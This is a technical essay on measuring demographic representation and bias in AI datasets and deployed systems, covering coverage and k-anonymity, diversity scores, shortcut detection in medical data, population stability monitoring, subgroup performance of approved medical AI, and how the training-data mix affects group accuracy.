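| Representation bias | Are specific races or sexes under- or over-represented? | Share of women earning over $50,000 ÷ share of men earning over $50,000 | 10.9% ÷ 30.6% = 0.36 |

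Neither calculation measures what it is meant to measure. The coverage formula counts a category as present if it has even one record. A file with 32,557 white people and one person from each of the other four categories would also score 100%. ETSI's definition of coverage, that no significant segment should be missing or under-represented, is better than the formula.

The other calculation takes the ratio of favourable outcomes that the four-fifths rule uses in hiring and applies it to what people earned in 1994. It compares incomes, not numbers of people. Deleting nine out of ten women at random would leave the score near 0.36, because the remaining women would have roughly the same earnings. A file that accurately reflected a country where women earned less would still get a poor score.

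Of the 32,561 people, 21,790 (67%) are men. Women make up about half of American adults, so their representation ratio is about 0.66 and the total variation distance by sex is about 0.17. The shortfall would be smaller if the reference population were people in paid work, since women made up a smaller share of that group, but ETSI named the whole US population. Either way, the imbalance affects neither of ETSI's scores.

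A developer who tried to raise the 0.36 score could make women's underrepresentation worse. Deleting records of low-earning women until women in the file were as likely as men to be high earners would bring the score to 1, but it would remove 6,915 of the 10,771 women and cut their share of the file from 33% to 15%.

An income gap in training data matters because a model that learns to predict earnings from this file will learn the gap too. The developer should report the gap separately from the number of people in each group, because it is a difference in outcomes.

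### When counting exposes people

Measuring group representation can also identify individuals. ETSI tests for this using *k*-anonymity, where *k* is the smallest number of people in a dataset who share the same combination of identifying facts. If *k* is 20, someone who knows those facts about a person can narrow the search to no fewer than 20 records, which ETSI counts as a risk of 1/20.

ETSI grouped people in the census file by age, race, sex and country of birth. The smallest group had one member, so *k* was 1 and the risk was 100%. That risk applies only to the most exposed people. A 38-year-old white man born in the United States shares all four traits with many others in the file. An attacker who knew these four facts about one of the exposed people could find their record and see their occupation, marital status and income bracket.

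If *k* is calculated over the same combinations as the coverage measure described above, the two are equal, since both are the smallest count in any non-empty combination. A low value means that the dataset contains few people from some group and that those people are easy to identify. Detailed records therefore pose the greatest risk to the people about whom a developer most needs more information.

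Collecting data from more people in the group solves both problems, but it is the most expensive option. ETSI recommends making the facts less precise or removing records. Replacing exact ages with ten-year bands protects people and still allows useful comparisons. Removing the records of the rarest people raises *k* but makes the dataset less representative. A developer can also keep the full records private and publish only counts, leaving out any below a threshold such as twenty. Outsiders can't tell whether a blank means nineteen people or none, so the developer should at least say which combinations are empty.

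A higher *k* does not always protect sensitive information. In another ETSI example, two people in their forties from the same postal area form a group, and both have flu. An attacker would therefore guess either one's medical condition correctly every time, although ETSI gives the chance as 50%.

### Diversity without categories

All of these measures need someone to sort records into groups. Other measures represent each item as a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and give higher scores to collections whose vectors differ more.

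Geometric diversity is the volume of the shape that the items' feature vectors span. It equals √det(DᵀD), where D is a matrix with one column per item. For two vectors of length 1, this is the area of a parallelogram, which is 1 if they are at right angles, 0.5 if they are 30° apart and 0 if they are identical. A collection scores zero if it contains a single duplicate or has more items than features, and the second condition makes the measure unsuitable for most complete datasets. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also note that it cannot compare collections of different sizes, since that would be like comparing an area with a volume. It is more useful for choosing a small, varied selection from a larger set.

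The Vendi score extends the effective number of groups to items without categories. The user chooses a way to score the similarity of two items, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and fills in a table of similarities for all n items. Dividing the table by n and calculating its eigenvalues, which show how the items cluster, gives numbers λ that add up to 1. The score is then

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ × ln(λ))

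The Vendi score of a thousand photographs ranges from 1, if they are all copies of one photograph, to 1,000, if they have nothing in common. Two photographs with a similarity of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and a score of 1.2, while two with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.8. If items in the same group count as identical and items in different groups as having nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the group shares and the score equals the effective number of groups.

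A diversity score depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, scored nine sets of handwritten digits in which software had made the strokes thinner, thicker, broken or swollen. The set of thick digits was the least diverse of the nine when they compared the digits pixel by pixel, but the most diverse when they compared the directions of the edges. A developer could therefore get a good score by choosing the similarity measure that produces one.

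Neither version measures the diversity of people directly. A thousand photographs of white men in different rooms could easily get a higher pixel-based score than a thousand passport photographs of people from all over the world. The score can reveal near-duplicates and visual monotony in a collection, but it can't replace counting the people in each group.

Sourget and colleagues also divided about 108,000 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital by the patient's sex and by scanner, and trained models on each subset to detect a collapsed lung. The Vendi scores had little relation to how well the models performed. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares a dataset's image features with those of a reference set, tracked performance better. That makes sense, because training data need to resemble the cases a system will be used on, and variety alone doesn't guarantee this. But with only five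 subsets and one disease, the comparison is weak evidence for preferring any measure over another.

### Unlabelled images and web text

Developers often train models on images and text from the web, where nobody has recorded who appears in the images or who wrote the text. They can still estimate each demographic group's share of the data without labelling every item.

The most dependable method is to draw a random sample and have people label it. If 4% of 2,000 sampled images show someone over 70, the true share is probably within 0.9 percentage points of 4%, whether the full collection has a million images or a billion. But a group that appears in one image in a thousand would appear only about twice in that sample.

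Software can label the whole collection, but the developer has to correct for its mistakes. If it detects a known fraction of the people in a group (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a known fraction of everyone else (the false positive rate), then

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the software flags 8% of images as showing someone over 70, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The true share is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, half of what the software reports. The correction is sensitive to errors in the rates. If the false positive rate on these images is really 7%, the true share is only 1.4%. The developer should measure both rates on a hand-labelled sample from the same collection instead of relying on the figures that came with the software.

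Captions are an easier way to estimate who is pictured, but people tend to mention a characteristic when they find it unusual. A search for "female surgeon" and "male surgeon" would miss all the pictures captioned only "surgeon".

Measuring the languages in a text dataset usually starts with software that identifies each language by its typical sequences of letters. This works well for common languages but can fail badly for rare ones. Suppose one web page in 10,000 is in a particular language, and the software recognises 95% of those pages but mislabels one in a thousand of all the others as that language. In a million pages, it will find 95 of the 100 real ones and add about 1,000 false ones. More than nine tenths of the pages it labels as that language will be mislabelled, and the language will seem more than ten times as common as it is. A speaker of the language would quickly notice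 the error by reading 50 of those pages.

The developer then has to choose what to count and which population to compare it with. A language's share of a dataset depends on whether the developer counts pages, words or tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), because some languages need many more tokens than others to say the same thing. If 2% of the world's people speak a language and it supplies 0.1% of the words in a dataset, its representation ratio is 0.05 against the world's speakers. The ratio could be far higher against the users of a product sold only in Europe.

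Counting data by language, even with correct labels, can hide a narrow selection of countries. Zhao and colleagues discuss the Broad Twitter Corpus, a collection of English posts from the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its makers aimed for diversity but did not have enough local workers to cover more countries, so it leaves out English-speaking countries such as Botswana and Singapore.

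Counting words such as "Muslim" or "disabled" measures how often people write about a group, not how often its members write. A forum full of insults about a group would raise the count. Identifying the authors usually requires information about the source, such as where a newspaper publishes, and many web pages lack it.

Scores for the diversity of text have a similar limit. Sourget and colleagues measured how much the wording of texts overlapped, and used a multilingual model that turns text into vectors to measure how similar their meanings were. Such models aim to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so a collection containing the same text in twenty languages might score as repetitive. That is reasonable if the developer wants variety of content, but the mix of languages needs a separate measure.

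### Hidden patterns in medical data

A model can learn misleading patterns even from a dataset that matches its population on every attribute. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, published in August 2026, gives the example of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics use different cameras, and the cancer clinic's pictures often include a ruler for tracking tumour growth. A model can score well by associating rulers and cameras with cancer, and then fail on a photograph from a patient's phone. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A radiology resident told Sourget and colleagues that scanners were the main source of diversity in X-rays, but adding a second scanner to the training data led their model to use a shortcut.

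G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, looks for such patterns before anyone trains the medical model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe two measurements that it makes for each recorded attribute, whether that is the patient's sex or the width of the image:

- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer. It is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|A), which means the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y minus the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the attribute A.
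- Detectability is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or text itself.

A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute is correlated with the diagnosis and can be detected in the image. If every picture from one clinic shows cancer but nothing in the pictures reveals the clinic, a model can't exploit the pattern. Where a model might have been guessing an attribute such as the clinic from the cancer itself, the researchers trained separate models on benign and malignant images to predict the attribute.

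They tried the tool on a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing information.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes, the height and width of an image, have nothing to do with the patient. They probably indicate the camera or the clinic, and a model could infer them even after the researchers resized every picture to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to the diagnosis as strongly as these attributes were, and then reversed the link in the test. The area under the curve, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and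 a perfect model scores 1, fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case because it assumes the mark is perfectly visible and the link reverses completely in use.

The tool also works on text and tables. In 5,201 extracts from medical notes, which the researchers used to study stigmatising language about patients, the doctor's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the children's patients were Black. In 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. Whether staff took a measurement can reflect how ill they thought the patient was, or simply the hospital's usual practice.

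The zero for skin colour in the table means that skin colour reveals almost nothing about the diagnosis in this dataset. It doesn't show that the dataset includes enough dark-skinned patients, because a shortage of them would by itself keep the figure low. If 1% of patients had dark skin and 40% of their lesions were malignant, compared with 20% for everyone else, knowing skin colour would still remove only about 0.2% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. A developer still has to count the dark-skinned patients and test the model on them.

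G-AUDIT only ranks attributes that might be shortcuts. A person with medical knowledge has to decide whether each one is a shortcut or a legitimate clue, as age often is for cancer. The tool can only examine attributes that someone recorded. The skin collection has no column for rulers, so someone would still have to look at the pictures to find that problem.

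## Measuring representation once a system is in use

A dataset that matches its reference population when a system launches can stop matching it later as the people who use the system change. Banks, for example, use scorecards to estimate whether a borrower will default. These models turn facts such as income and past debts into points. A scorecard built mainly on men's applications becomes less representative if more women start to apply, an example from *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023).

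A system may also be used in a place where the people differ from those it was developed on. Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to US hospitals, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled value of 0.65 from other hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

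The hardest change to notice is when people stop using a system that fails them. Suppose 1,000 tenants each phone the city housing office's repairs line once a month, and 200 of them speak English as a second language. The line's software fails on 40% of those tenants' calls and 5% of everyone else's, and anyone whose call fails stops calling. By the third month, second-language speakers have dropped from 20% of callers to 9%. The overall failure rate has dropped from 12% to 8%, although the software hasn't changed.

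People can also be left out of the results after a single visit. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports that staff could not get a photograph from 10.5% of 875 patients, and that the software could not analyse the photographs of another 26.1%. An accuracy figure based on the remaining patients leaves out more than a third of the people who came to be tested.

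### Two kinds of change

Errors can rise because the mix of people in the data has changed or because the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Statisticians call the first covariate shift and the second concept drift. The invented figures below show why the overall error rate isn't enough to distinguish them.

| | Users in groups A and B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Errors overall |
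| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | 50% and 50% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Different users | 70% and 30% | 12% | 4% | 9.6% |
| Different relationship | 50% and 50% | 15.2% | 4% | 9.6% |

When the mix of users changes, the system works as well as before for each group, but more people now belong to the group it serves badly. The developer needs to reduce errors for that group, and more data from it may help. When the relationship between people's characteristics and outcomes changes, the system's old answers are no longer correct even for the same people, perhaps because a recession has made a once-safe occupation risky. More records from before the recession would not help.

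A change in how an input is measured can look like a change in the people it describes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everybody's credit history for a marketing campaign, every applicant looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed.

### The monitoring loop

To catch these changes, the organisation running a system has to repeat a series of checks for as long as the system is in use. The checks for the repairs line might work as follows.

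1. **Log the inputs.** The housing office records every attempt, including abandoned calls and requests for a human. If it logs only completed calls, it loses the people it most needs to count.
2. **Obtain or estimate group membership.** The office asks a random sample of callers about their first language. It should use the same question as for the training recordings, since a different one could change a group's measured share by itself.
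3. **Compare with the training data.** The office also compares callers with its tenants as a whole. If the recordings and the current callers both include too few second-language speakers, comparing one with the other will show no problem.
4. **Measure performance by group.** Staff listen to a fixed number of calls from each group, however small, and check what the software understood.
5. **Set an alarm.** Before launch, the office decides what size of change or error rate requires action, who will receive the alarm and how soon that person must respond.
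6. **Act.** Someone finds the cause, then picks a remedy. The office might send second-language speakers' calls to staff while the developer collects recordings and retrains the software. It should also contact tenants who gave up, because they won't know that the line has improved.

### The population stability index

The usual measure for step 3 in banking is the population stability index (PSI). If *q* is a group's share of the training data and *p* is its share of current users, then

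PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

For the move from 50/50 to 70/30 in the table, group A contributes 0.20 × ln(1.4), or 0.067, and group B contributes −0.20 × ln(0.6), or 0.102, for a total of about 0.17. The index is zero in the table's last row because the mix of users has not changed, even though group A's errors have risen.

By the usual rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means no real change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate shift, and anything higher means a major one. Du Pisanie and colleagues quote a version that calls the middle range a "small change", and they find such rules hard to justify statistically.

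The rule also doesn't adjust for the number of people. With 20 users and no real change, chance would produce a split of 70/30 or worse about one time in nine. In very large samples, a change can be statistically significant but too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues consider a group of 100,000 customers in which the share of men goes from 50% to 50.5%. Chance would produce a change that large only 0.15% of the time, which is strong evidence of a change by a standard statistical test. But the PSI is 0.0001, and no bank would rebuild a model over it. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a standard error for the index, so that a bank can test whether a shift is more than chance, though the bank would still have to decide whether the shift is big enough to matter.

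A worse flaw for measuring representativeness, which the index shares with total variation distance, is that changes in small groups barely affect it. If a group loses four fifths of its share, falling from 1% of users to 0.2%, the PSI is only 0.013. The group would have to shrink to about one user in two million before the index reached 0.1. If the last member then leaves, the index becomes infinite because the formula divides by zero.

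Du Pisanie and colleagues also review an alternative, the largest relative change in any group, |p − q|/q, which is 0.8 in this example. It has the opposite weakness of overreacting to small groups. Among 1,000 users, a 1% group should have 10 members, but chance could easily make it 5 or 15. A sensible approach would be to use the PSI for the overall mix and track each small group's count separately, over a period long enough to tell a real change from chance.

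### Late and missing outcomes

Step 4 requires knowing whether the system was right. A bank usually has to wait 12 months to see whether a borrower defaults, so it monitors the mix of applicants in the meantime. Outcomes in cancer screening take even longer. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied breast scans from August 2024 to February 2025, followed the patients until April 2026 and published in October 2026. Until outcomes are known, a clinic can track earlier signs by group, such as how many images the software can't read or how often doctors overrule it.

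For some outcomes, an organisation has data only on the people its system approved. Suppose a lender gets 1,500 applications from one group, approves 500 and sees 450 repay. Its 90% repayment rate would look healthy even if 600 of the 1,000 people it refused would also have repaid. In that case, it would have approved only 450 of 1,050 good borrowers, a true positive rate of 43%. Equalised odds depends on the true positive rate, which the lender can't calculate from its records.

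A lender could estimate how many of the people it refuses would have repaid by approving a random 100 of them. If 60 repay, the true share among everyone it refuses is probably between 50% and 70%. But the other 40 default, which costs the lender money and damages the borrowers' credit records. The method is reasonable for small loans but indefensible where a wrong approval could injure someone. In medicine, experts can instead check a random sample of the patients the system cleared.

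du Pisanie and colleagues also report a proposal to leave out of the monitoring any category of applicant to whom the bank never lends, since errors there don't affect its profits. That makes sense for managing the bank's risk. For checking representativeness it is a bad idea, because a group that the system always refuses would disappear from view.

### Chance alarms

Monitoring more groups produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 24 groups every month, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. At least one false alarm will occur in about 71% of months (1 − 0.95²⁴), and staff will see about 14 false alarms a year and soon learn to ignore them.

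Dividing the 5% by 24 keeps the monthly chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real problems harder to detect, especially in small groups. It is usually better to collect a fresh sample from the flagged group after an alarm, and to act if the problem shows up again. If the possible harm is severe, the developer should switch the group to a human process while checking.

### Chatbots

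A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to monitor by group. The company that runs it usually knows a user's language and rough location, but not their ethnicity or whether they have a disability. Guessing from conversations is unreliable, since someone who asks about hearing aids may be asking for a parent. It also creates a sensitive profile of a person who never agreed to one. The company has no single outcome to measure either, because one user may want a poem and another may want help with a tax form.

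A voluntary survey underrepresents groups that are less likely to reply. If 10% of a chatbot's users are over 70 and they are half as likely to reply as everyone else, they will make up only about 5% of the replies. The company could instead recruit a panel from each group and pay its members to use the chatbot for their own tasks and judge the answers. It can also send the chatbot the same request in different dialects and compare the replies. This requires no personal data, but it tests only the differences that someone thought to write down.

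### Approved medical AI at new sites

Medical devices provide the best evidence on how approved systems perform by group. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of software from eight of 25 invited companies on photographs from a diabetic eye-screening programme in north-east London. The images came from 202,886 screening visits in 2021 and 2022, and no company had used them for training. About 32% of the patients were white, 17% Black and 39% South Asian. The researchers compared each system's results with the final human grade.

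All eight systems caught at least 95% of the moderate-to-severe and most advanced cases, and each system's rate typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups. False positive rates varied far more between groups. The table shows, for four of the systems, the percentage of patients who had no disease needing referral but were flagged anyway.

| System | White | Black | South Asian |
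| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRISTi | 54.4 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| EyeArt | 35.8 | 48.1 | 39.7 |
| MONA | 10.0 | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| Retmarker | 32.5 | 23.6 | 19.4 |

Two eye-screening AI systems, EyeArt and MONA, wrongly flagged Black patients more often than white patients, while DRISTi and Retmarker did the reverse. A hospital therefore can't apply one correction to all such systems and has to measure the bias of the product it buys. These errors do limited harm to patients because a human grader reviews flagged images before any hospital referral. Rudnicka and colleagues describe performance as equitable, which is accurate for detecting serious disease but not for false positives. The 17 companies that did not take part in the study may also have had weaker products.

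The study also shows how much leaving out failed cases can change a group's result. Human graders found some patients' photographs too poor to grade, and these patients also need follow-up. With these patients included, MONA flagged 87.4% of the under-30s who needed follow-up and 59.1% of those aged 75 or over. Excluding them raises the figures to 90.2% and 76.2% and halves the gap between the age groups.

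Ambinder and colleagues examined a mammography system, Transpara, in routine use at a US hospital group. They compared patients by medical history, a grouping that no list of protected attributes would have suggested. Across 24,427 scans, the rate of false elevated-risk ratings was 2.7% for women with no previous procedure, 5.9% for women who had had breast surgery and 6.2% for women with a metal clip left by a biopsy. They conclude that the system's ability to detect cancer was "preserved" in the last two groups, but those groups included only 21 and 20 cancers. The measured detection rate after surgery was 90.5%, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 71%.

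Epic's newer sepsis model gave very different results from one hospital system to another, even after the software was adjusted to each site's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, where the area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients. The study excluded 10% to 30% of each site's sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available.

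Some systems do not get worse at a new site or for a smaller group. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* reports that a system that detects a weak heart from its electrical signals performed similarly across racial groups at four sites, with 716 American Indian participants. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covers 306,839 UK mammograms and reports that a human reader with AI as the second reader did at least as well as two human readers in every subgroup. The human may have caught some of the AI's mistakes in that study.

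### What approved devices disclose

Hospitals often can't look up how a device performed for different groups, because few manufacturers publish those results or the demographics of the people tested. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 31 (4.5%) gave the demographics of the people studied, and 60 (8.7%) reported performance for separate groups.

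Disclosure has since improved. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 77 of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (45.8%) reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the people in their data. Only 26 (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity, though an earlier review had put that figure at 3.6% for 1995 to 2023. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than appears in the summaries, but a hospital choosing a device can't see it.

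In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) found 545 studies that tested commercial AI for medical imaging. Only 77 reported both the number of patients in each demographic group and the results for those groups. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group.

A good overall detection rate guarantees very little about the rate for a particular group. If a system detects a share *S* of all cases and a group makes up a share *x* of them, the lowest possible detection rate for the group is 1 − (1 − S)/x. Walston and colleagues apply this to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%. If women are 47% of the cases, the product could be detecting only 66% of the cases in women. If a group makes up 14% of the cases, a system could miss all of them and still detect 86% of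 cases overall.

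## How the mix of training data changes accuracy for each group

When a system makes more mistakes on one group than another, developers often suspect that its training data included too few people from that group. Changing the mix of the data sometimes works well, but it can also make no difference or make predictions worse.

### Ways to change the mix

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a penalty for wrong answers, on the training data. If *L* is the average loss on one group's records and *s* is that group's share of the data, ordinary training minimises Σ s × L, summed over all groups. The average loss of a group with 10% of the records gets 10% of the weight. Developers can change this weighting in several ways.

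| Method | Effect on the training objective | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect more records from the group | Raises *s* and makes *L* a better guide to the group's errors in use | Cost, and the burden on the people recorded |
| Oversample (repeat existing records) | Raises *s*, but *L* still comes from the same people | The model may memorise the repeated records |
| Reweight | Replaces *s* with a chosen weight, often the group's share of the population | A few unusual records can have a large influence |
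| Train for the worst-off group | Minimises the largest *L* instead of the weighted sum | A group with many wrong labels can dominate training |
| Add synthetic records | Raises *s* with artificial examples | The examples can be unrealistic or too alike |

Suppose a population is 70% group A and 30% group B, but the training data has 900 records from A and 100 from B. Reweighting to match the population multiplies the loss on each A record by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and on each B record by 0.3/0.1, or 3. Group B now has 30% of the total weight, but the data still covers only 100 of its members, and a wrongly labelled record from B counts three times as much as it did before reweighting.

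*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) proves that collecting records in the right proportions is better than correcting the wrong proportions with weights. Both can give each group the same influence, but collecting the right proportions makes the estimated loss vary less from sample to sample. The paper also tests the methods on five datasets, with the training set size fixed. Reweighting had little effect on two of them and made predictions of book ratings worse. On both image tasks, training for the worst-off group reduced group errors more than resampling did. Both methods helped most when one group was almost absent from the data, and much less when the mix was already close to the best one.

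Synthetic data can't supply information that its source lacks. SMOTE, a common method, creates each new record by blending two similar real ones, so it won't produce a kind of person missing from the data. Synthetic records are more useful when they draw on another source. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* describes RayDINO, a large model pretrained on 840,000 chest X-rays. The paper reports that, after further training on artificial X-rays computed from mostly American and Chinese CT scans, RayDINO outlined anatomy on real X-rays from Japan and Vietnam better than rival pretrained models. The test did not measure whether synthetic images can close a gap between groups.

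### Dividing a fixed budget

If a developer can afford a fixed number of records, how many should come from each group? Rolf and colleagues answer this with a scaling rule for a group's error:

error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the total from all groups. The first term falls only as the group's own records increase, while the second falls as records from any group increase. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. The constants σ² and τ² set the size of the first two terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink.

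If p is the same for every group, the split that minimises error across the whole population gives each group a share proportional to

(γ × σ²)^(1/(p + 1))

where γ is the group's share of the population. The second and third terms don't affect the answer, because they are the same however the developer divides the budget.

Suppose group A is 90% of the population, group B is 10%, and the budget is 1,000 records. With p = 1 and σ² = 10 for both groups, the first term adds these percentages to the error.

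| Records from A and B | Error in A | Error in B | Error across the population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 and 100 (proportional) | 1.1 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 750 and 250 (the rule's answer) | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 500 and 500 (equal) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The split with the lowest overall error gives group B two and a half times its share of the population. Group A has so many records that losing 150 hardly affects its error, while adding 150 to group B cuts that group's error by more than half. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group should choose the equal split, which in this example has the same overall error as the proportional one. If group B were also harder to learn, with σ² four times as large, the split with the lowest overall error would give it 40% of the records.

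Real datasets follow the rule only roughly. In one of the five, a model had to tell things that move by air (birds and planes) from things that move on land (horses and cars), and the groups were animals and vehicles. Each group's error depended almost entirely on its own images. For animals, the fitted p was 0.47, so doubling their images would cut the first term by about 28%. For women in the 1994 US census file, p was 0.018, so doubling their records would cut it by only about 1%. The formula for the best split assumes that the exponents are the same for every group, but they differed. Rolf and colleagues also warn against relying on any single estimate.

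The researchers also used a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy to estimate which mix in a larger dataset would minimise the error for the worse-predicted genre. On average, this mix produced a lower error for the worse-predicted genre than equal or proportional sampling did, without raising the overall error. But the recommended mix varied widely between pilots. One genre's recommended share ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% for one of 40,000. A developer should therefore collect data in stages and recalculate the mix after each one.

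The rule also assumes that extra records never make a model worse. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in a collection of skin images assembled from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. Leaving out that study's images raised the area under the curve from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

### When the mix hardly matters

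Under the scaling rule, if σ² is zero for every group, any split works equally well. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is often close to the truth. They fine-tuned (further trained) models that had already learned a task, using datasets of a fixed size. For each attribute, they made 11 mixes in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%.

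The results varied greatly. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning data included only older patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included no images from that source. Alloula and colleagues tried fitting the scaling rule's power-law curves, but small changes in the data altered the fits too much, so they used straight lines instead.

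None of three common explanations predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data: rarity in the original data, poor model performance on the group, or an unusual proportion of positive cases. For example, X-rays of patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original data, but increasing their share did not reduce the model's loss on them.

What did predict the benefit was how differently the model represented the groups internally. A neural network turns each image or text into a list of numbers before its last layer makes a decision. Alloula and colleagues compared these lists for people from different groups who had the same correct answer, using the total variation distance. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, and two versions of the last layer differ only in the mix used to train them, then

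change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix can't alter either group's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points.

In one test, a model had to decide whether handwritten digits, coloured red or green, were odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, so the model represented red and green digits almost identically, and removing one colour from the fine-tuning data had little effect on its accuracy. But the model represented high digits differently from low ones, and removing either set sharply reduced its accuracy on that set.

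The pattern also held for two radiology models pretrained on more than a million images each. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by scan type or viewing angle raised average group accuracy by about 3 points. A developer could measure the distances between groups first, then prioritize balancing the data by the attributes that separate them most.

I would be wary of using this result to avoid collecting data on small groups.

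The estimated distance is unreliable for groups with few records, and the smallest group in the skin-lesion data had only 60. The attributes were also coarse, so the finding that the balance of white and non-white patients doesn't matter can't be applied to any single ethnic group in the non-white category. The experiments mostly varied how a fixed number of records was divided among groups, so it's unclear how much a group would gain from additional records.

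### Bias, variance and noise

More data can close only part of a gap between groups. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the facts available. Two people with identical records may have different outcomes.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that comes from a model's typical prediction differing from the best possible one, perhaps because the model can draw only straight lines.
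- Variance is the error that comes from the particular people who happened to be in the training data. A different sample would have produced a different model.

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, variance counts as negative where the typical prediction is wrong, because any model that disagrees with that prediction is right. The figures in this invented example are percentages of people.

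| Source of error | Group A | Group B | Gap | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 3 | 5 | 2 | Record more facts about each person |
| Bias | 1 | 2 | 1 | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 2 | 8 | 6 | Collect more records |
| Total | 6 | 15 | 9 | |

Unlimited data would remove the variance and shrink the gap from 9 points to 3. To close the remaining 3 points without making predictions worse for group A, the developer would have to change the model and find out more about the people in group B.

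Chen and colleagues trained a model on the 1994 census file to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%. The fitted curves suggested that, with unlimited data, the gap in missed high earners would still be about 4 percentage points and the gap in false positives would stay at about 8.

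Much of the remaining problem was among managers and executives, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the variables in the dataset predict managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories would help more than extra records.

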